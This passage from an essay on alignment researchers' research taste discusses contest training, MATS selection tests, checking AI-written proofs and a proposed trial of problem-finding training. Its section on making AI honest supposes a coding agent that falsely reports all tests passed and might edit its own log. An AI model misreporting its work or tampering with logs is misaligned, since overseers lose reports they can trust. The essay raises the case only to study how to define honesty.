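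However, a model can score well at predicting a field's next papers even if the field is going the wrong way. If Wentworth is right that most alignment researchers are streetlighting, a model that predicted their work perfectly would mostly predict more streetlighting. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) asked models to choose between the direction a paper's authors had recommended and a plausible alternative. When models disagreed with the authors, they sometimes agreed with each other. A team that asked five models for advice might therefore get advice closer to one opinion than to five independent ones.

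None of this shows that finding problems will remain a human task. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap on their benchmark. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), the researcher M. Levent Doğan asks why AI should stop at proving theorems. Gowers has seen a related expectation fail. His group in Cambridge tried to get computers to prove interesting theorems by studying how people do it, but language models then learned to do it without the group's insights. Choosing a career on the assumption that AI can't acquire research taste is a considerable risk.

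### Checking the machine's work

OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). At a week each, one specialist would need about 14 years to check them all. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and that 14 others had needed repairs. Contestants might be good at checking such proofs, because they have to find the gaps in their own without help.

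In mathematics, though, software is taking over that job too. About 42% of the results came with a complete certificate from Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement means the same as the original question, so a person still has to compare them. For example, the contest problem about n + 1 numbers asks for a proof that one of them must divide another. If someone carelessly formalised it so that a number could count as dividing itself, Lean would correctly certify a one-line proof, but the original problem would still be unsolved. To catch this error, a person needs to understand the purpose of the question.

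Alignment research contains fewer proofs, and its mistakes are often harder to locate. Baig and colleagues used Fable 5 to sort 129 disagreements between their researchers by main cause:

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about how techniques or future AI would behave | 23% |
| Different weights for importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
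| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

A careful reader would avoid the misreadings and might sort out some of the confusing passages, but these two causes account for less than a quarter of the disagreements. Nearly twice as many came from different expectations or priorities, with neither researcher making a mistake. If checking AI-written alignment research is similar, contest training would help with the smaller part of that work.

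The larger part could also matter more. Roytburg and Shi quote a warning by Bowkis and colleagues that alignment research could survive extensive human checks, suggest that a new model is safe to release, and still be catastrophically wrong. Each experiment might be sound, so that a line-by-line check would find no errors, but the behaviour it measured might be a poor guide to what the model would do after release.

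### Where the judges come from

Choosing questions and checking answers both take judgement, which people have usually acquired by solving problems themselves. The Fields medallists point out that years of training have developed people's understanding and their ability to ask new questions, as well as producing answers. If AI supplies the answers, fewer people may get that training.

Gowers agrees that people learn from problems they fail to solve. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and, as he reconstructs it, began with the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have differences of 7, 19, 37 and 61. Taking differences again gives 12, 18 and 24, and a third time gives 6 and 6. He discovered that repeatedly taking differences eventually gives a constant for any power. This got him no closer to a proof, but when his teachers reached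 the topic years later, he understood it much better than he otherwise would have.

Contests can still offer this kind of practice, because their problems had known solutions long before AI could solve them. Teachers might therefore have good reason to keep setting these problems, even if alignment organisations have good reason to stop hiring people for their speed at solving them.

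## Whether problem finding can be tested or taught

Alignment organisations still test for speed. MATS mentors and Anthropic have both used a timed coding test from CodeSignal, and *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes an applicant taking it once and submitting the result to both. According to an applicant's report in Glassdoor's *Anthropic Interview*, candidates for an Anthropic safety fellowship in 2025 took a CodeSignal test before any interview, and those who advanced did a 55-minute coding challenge.

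These tests look a lot like the IOI, with fully stated tasks, a time limit and automatic marking. The journal *Olympiads in Informatics* published a paper in 2011 on using olympiad-style assessment to screen programmers for jobs. Yet MATS warns that its programme may not suit people who want tightly scoped tasks with well-defined answers.

### What the coding test predicted

MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares applicants' test scores with their outcomes in three rounds of selection. The scores predicted fairly well who got in. In the latest round, a randomly chosen successful applicant outscored a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 78% of the time. But among those admitted, scores had almost no relationship to mentors' later ratings, with correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02.

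This is weaker evidence against the test than it looks, because mentors rated only the people who got in, roughly a tenth of those tested. If scores had a correlation of 0.4 with later performance among all applicants, and MATS had admitted the top tenth by score alone, the correlation among those admitted would be about 0.18, which is hard to distinguish from zero with 60 or 70 people. MATS also considered other qualities, so anyone admitted with a low score probably had other strengths, as with Google's contest winners. In all three rounds, people with lower scores tended to get higher ratings for commitment to MATS's mission, which fits this explanation.

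The ratings also covered subject skill, execution and knowledge of AI safety, but not problem finding. An overview of the same records, MATS (2026), found that a single factor accounted for 60–70% of the variation in the ratings, so a mentor who was impressed by a fellow tended to rate them highly on everything. The overview recommended dropping the CodeSignal test or giving it less weight.

Other information about applicants didn't predict the ratings very well either. In MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, everything on the application together accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in the three rounds. These figures are probably too high, because a model that fits several features to about 60 people will partly fit noise.

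### A test of research taste

MATS now tries to test research taste directly. Applicants for experimental research take a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning, then standardised assessments of research taste and technical implementation. The coding assessment takes three to five hours, so speed presumably matters less than it did.

A successful applicant describes a 2026 version of the taste test in *My MATS 11.0 application experience*. In about an hour and a half, applicants read about a fictional situation involving AI, came up with hypotheses, and decided which follow-ups to prioritise. The test is much closer to problem finding than anything in the IMO, although someone else chose the situation.

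MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that 393 applicants took a test of this kind for the summer 2026 round. Mentors listed 47% of those with the top grade as people they wanted, but only 12% of those with the bottom grade. The test scores had almost no correlation (0.03) with the main score MATS gave applicants for their research, technical and soft skills. The two halves of the test had a correlation of 0.64 with each other, according to MATS's *D4 — Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships*, so the scores weren't just noise. The test therefore seems to measure something that a strong technical record doesn't show, at least among people who had already passed the earlier filters.

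It's less clear that the test measures taste. The 24 people MATS flagged for misusing AI on it scored as high on average as the top group. Mentors also seem to have known the results, so their choices may partly reflect the test itself. To validate the test, MATS would have to check whether high scorers go on to ask better questions, and the analysis was done too early to tell.

Any test that decides who gets in will attract coaching, as Hardy's Tripos did. The successful applicant advises others to write about topics that few people will choose and to avoid obvious follow-ups. Following this advice may well impress a tired mentor, but an unusual question isn't necessarily worth answering.

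### Watching people work

An employer can also test people by giving them some research to do. *ARC is hiring!* (Christiano and Xu, 2021) describes interviews followed by a paid day-long work sample, for people who enjoy proposing algorithms and counterexamples. ARC thought a good applicant might already have ideas about eliciting latent knowledge, even ones that didn't work, and preferred a longer trial where possible. The day-long sample shows whether someone can invent a proposal and then find its flaw, but not whether they can find a question, because ARC has already chosen it. According to ARC, most of its staff now join first as visiting researchers, typically for ten weeks.

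Some of the employers and funders whom MATS Research interviewed in late 2025 wanted to observe candidates for longer, because a three-month project often doesn't show whether someone can work independently or does well only under close supervision. Others suggested four-week trials, which would let them see four or five times as many candidates but produce less research. The interviewees also wanted structured evaluations from mentors, covering taste, independence, speed and communication. Ordinary academic references were little help, since "every professor says their students are brilliant".

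About 2,200 people applied for around 120 places in MATS's summer 2026 round. The table shows how much time each method would take if every applicant went through it, counting 2,000 hours as a working year.

| Method | Hours per applicant | Total for 2,200 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a contest score | Almost none | Almost none |
| Taste test | 1.5 | 1.7 years |
| Day-long work sample | 8 | 9 years |
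| Four-week trial | 160 | 176 years |
| Ten-week visit | 400 | 440 years |

Those hours count only the applicants' time, and supervisors would have to add their own. Longer trials also exclude people who can't leave a job or a degree for a month. So an employer needs a quick way to choose who gets a trial, and few kinds of evidence take less effort to get than a contest score. The score also comes from a supervised exam, which matters more now that applicants can ask an AI to do their take-home tests.

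Mentor evaluations also take fairly little extra work, since the mentor has already spent three months with the fellow. But they exist only for people admitted to a programme. If mentors form one overall impression, separate marks for taste and independence may add little. Asking the mentor to describe a question the fellow raised without prompting would probably be more informative.

### From contest problems to questions

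If problem finding is easy to teach, testing for it matters less, because contest winners can learn it after they start research. Khovanova and Stanley describe how students who already enjoy solving problems can move into research. The first step is to set their own time limits. A researcher can put a problem aside, work on another and come back, but has to measure progress in small increments. The next steps are to generalise and to look out for things that seem odd, such as a sequence in which most terms end in 9, or similar formulas in two unrelated courses.

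We can try generalising the contest problem about numbers that divide each other by asking how many numbers from 1 to 8 you must pick to guarantee a chain of three, each dividing the next. The answer is seven. Grouping the numbers by their odd part gives {1, 2, 4, 8}, {3, 6}, {5} and {7}. A set with no such chain can include at most two numbers from each group, so it has at most six numbers. The numbers from 3 to 8 form such a set of six.

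Most contestants could learn to produce questions like this in an afternoon. But this one probably doesn't matter much, and the essay gives no procedure for identifying questions that matter.

Chen gives contestants gentler advice about starting open-ended projects. He suggests choosing one with perhaps a 50% chance of success, but says it matters most that the project is fun, because otherwise they won't keep working on it. That is sensible advice for teenagers, though contestants who look for something fun may choose another puzzle instead of an open-ended project.

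Young students can do research with help. *PRIMES STEP Experience* describes a programme in which a group of students in grades 7 to 9 found a connection between Sudoku and stable matching, the problem of pairing people up so that no two would rather be with each other than with their partners. But the article advises teachers on how to choose projects, so adults do some of the problem finding.

### Whose taste to copy

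Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, thinks research taste is mostly learned, though talent matters. In *My research process* (2025), he compares a new researcher to a neural network with too little training data. You can find out within hours or days that an experiment was badly designed, but it may take months to find out that the whole project was a bad idea. He therefore expects choosing problems to be the slowest skill to learn.

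His remedy is to get more data and learn more from it. He suggests predicting a mentor's answer and reasons before asking which experiment to run, predicting a paper's results before reading them, and keeping a log of what you expected from your own work. He advises beginners to rely on mentors or established directions for big choices, and warns that taste from another field often transfers poorly.

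In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2025) advises people to defer as little as possible. After about a decade working on what he considers the core problems, he thinks the field has failed even to state them well, so newcomers can't look them up. He recommends the builder and breaker game that ARC used for eliciting latent knowledge, and wants beginners to play it five or ten times as much as they otherwise would. He says they should attack complete plans for safe advanced AI, because someone working on one component can easily assume that another will handle the hard part. When a plan fails, he wants them to ask what other plans would fail for the same reason.

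He acknowledges that he offers this advice without evidence. *An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk* describes a version of the game and notes that Wentworth and another alignment researcher, Abram Demski, have similar ones.

In *Touch reality as soon as possible*, a 2023 post listed in LessWrong's *Research Taste*, Lawrence Chan advises newcomers to run a small experiment that could show their idea is wrong before they spend months polishing it. Chan once spent a month on a language model that processed sentences as trees, and thinks a toy task would have exposed the mistake much sooner. Proving new theorems about an idea can also count as touching reality, which should appeal to contest winners, although formal overreach shows the limits of this check.

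Nanda and Benson-Tilsen disagree mainly about whether there is anyone worth copying. A student who learns to predict a mentor's answers will acquire the mentor's taste, mistakes included. If most of the field is streetlighting, as Wentworth believes, students trained this way will learn to do the same. But a student who defers to nobody has to rely on untrained judgement, and may not notice when it is bad.

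There is very little data on whether any of this works. MATS reports that participants in one of its programmes reported an average gain of 1.35 points out of 10 in research taste, compared with 1.93 in breadth of knowledge. The participants rated themselves, and nobody compared them with similar people who hadn't taken part.

### Assuming the hard part away

In *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”*, Raymond Arnold, who runs workshops on reasoning, describes asking three junior alignment researchers to play Baba Is You, a puzzle game in which players push words around to change the rules. Players normally experiment as they go, but the researchers had to plan the whole solution before making a move and say how likely each step was to work.

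Three people each thought the level was impossible unless some doubtful assumption about the game was true, and gave that assumption about a 70% chance. When the plan based on it failed, they tried a second assumption and then a third, still at about 70%. All nine predictions were wrong, although one person had gone down to 60% near the end. If the predictions had been independent and the probabilities accurate, the chance of all nine being wrong would have been about 1 in 40,000.

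Contest training might encourage this mistake, because contestants know that a solution exists and can reasonably argue from that fact. Khovanova shows students how to eliminate answers in an American multiple-choice contest without reading the question. If the choices are (−2, 1), (−1, 2), (1, −2), (2, −1) and (4, 4), she rules out the last, because a good problem writer wouldn't make the right answer so easy to spot. She dislikes having to teach such tricks and says they give students only speed. Arnold's levels also had solutions, so some unlikely-looking assumption was true. The players' error was being so confident in the first one they thought of. An alignment researcher who reasons the same way makes a worse error, because the research problem may have no solution.

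A later group, which included more experienced people, did somewhat better. One member got the plan right the first time, and another failed but had given a suitably low probability of success.

Arnold concluded that people slip into imagining a more convenient world, and that everyone is still guessing what good taste in this kind of research looks like. He is more hopeful about researchers who have worked on several kinds of problem, who list their basic assumptions, and who have thought about what they would do if those assumptions were false. But he admits he has no result yet showing that his training helps. One reader thought the same anecdotes could equally be a reason to distrust abstract arguments that AI will be catastrophic.

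### Three ways to make AI honest

Suppose a research director tells a new recruit to "make AI honest", and the recruit has to write three versions precise enough to solve.

The first might be to build a model that answers at least 99% of 10,000 factual questions correctly. A model that did this would be very knowledgeable but could still lie about anything else, including its own actions, and an honest model that knew less would fail.

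Another version requires a coding agent to report every failed test and deleted file recorded in the system's log. This would catch an agent that claimed all its tests had passed when two had failed. It would not cover anything missing from the log, such as the agent's doubt that the tests check the right things, and it would be useless if the agent could edit the log.

The recruit could also ask for a scoring rule under which a system does best by stating the probability it believes. One solution is to count an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and make the penalty the square of the difference between that number and the stated probability. If a system believes rain has a 70% chance and says so, its expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If it claims to be certain of rain, its expected penalty is 0.3, and any answer other than 70% has an expected penalty above 0.21.

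However, someone has to find out whether it rained before applying the penalty, so the rule can't help with a theft that nobody can detect. It also doesn't guarantee that training will produce a system that cares about penalties.

A contest winner would probably like the scoring rule best, because its proof is short and it is clear when the problem is solved. The rule about logs is much less elegant, but it would be more useful right now to a company with an unreliable coding agent.

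This would make a reasonable training exercise. Students could exchange definitions and try to describe an AI system that meets the one they were given but still deceives someone. They would find out within minutes what they had missed, which takes months in a real project. No one seems to have tested whether this practice leads people to choose better research questions.

### A fair comparison

A programme the size of MATS could test this and compare contest winners with everyone else at the same time. It would set a minimum standard, then choose by lottery among the applicants who met it, with separate draws for those who had trained for competitions and those who hadn't. If mentors chose instead, they could bring back the selection effect that makes contest winners look worse than they are.

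Half of each group would practise problem finding by criticising proposals, predicting mentors' answers and writing precise versions of vague aims. The other half would spend the same hours on coding. At the start and the end, everyone would be given a vague worry about AI and a week to turn it into a research proposal, supervised closely enough that they couldn't have an AI write it. Experienced researchers would rate the proposals without knowing who wrote them or when.

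The first round of proposals would show whether a medal is a good sign in an applicant. Comparing people with similar ages, research experience and test results would show whether a medal adds any information beyond the test results. The difference between the first and second rounds would show whether the training worked.

The study would need about 64 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation if the ratings were accurate, and about 125 if half the variation in the ratings were noise. The noise could easily be worse, given how little the researchers in *TASTE* agreed when they judged proposals alone. Several people should therefore rate each proposal and discuss it. With 125 people in each group, the study would fill two MATS rounds. Finding out whether the training helps medallists more than others would take about four times as many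 people.

The programme should also check three years later how often other researchers have taken up each person's questions, because writing a good proposal in a week doesn't prove that someone can choose a good project.

MATS concluded that ranking applicants within the top fifth is largely guesswork, so drawing lots among them should do the programme very little harm. Mentors might still object to a lottery that turned away people they wanted.
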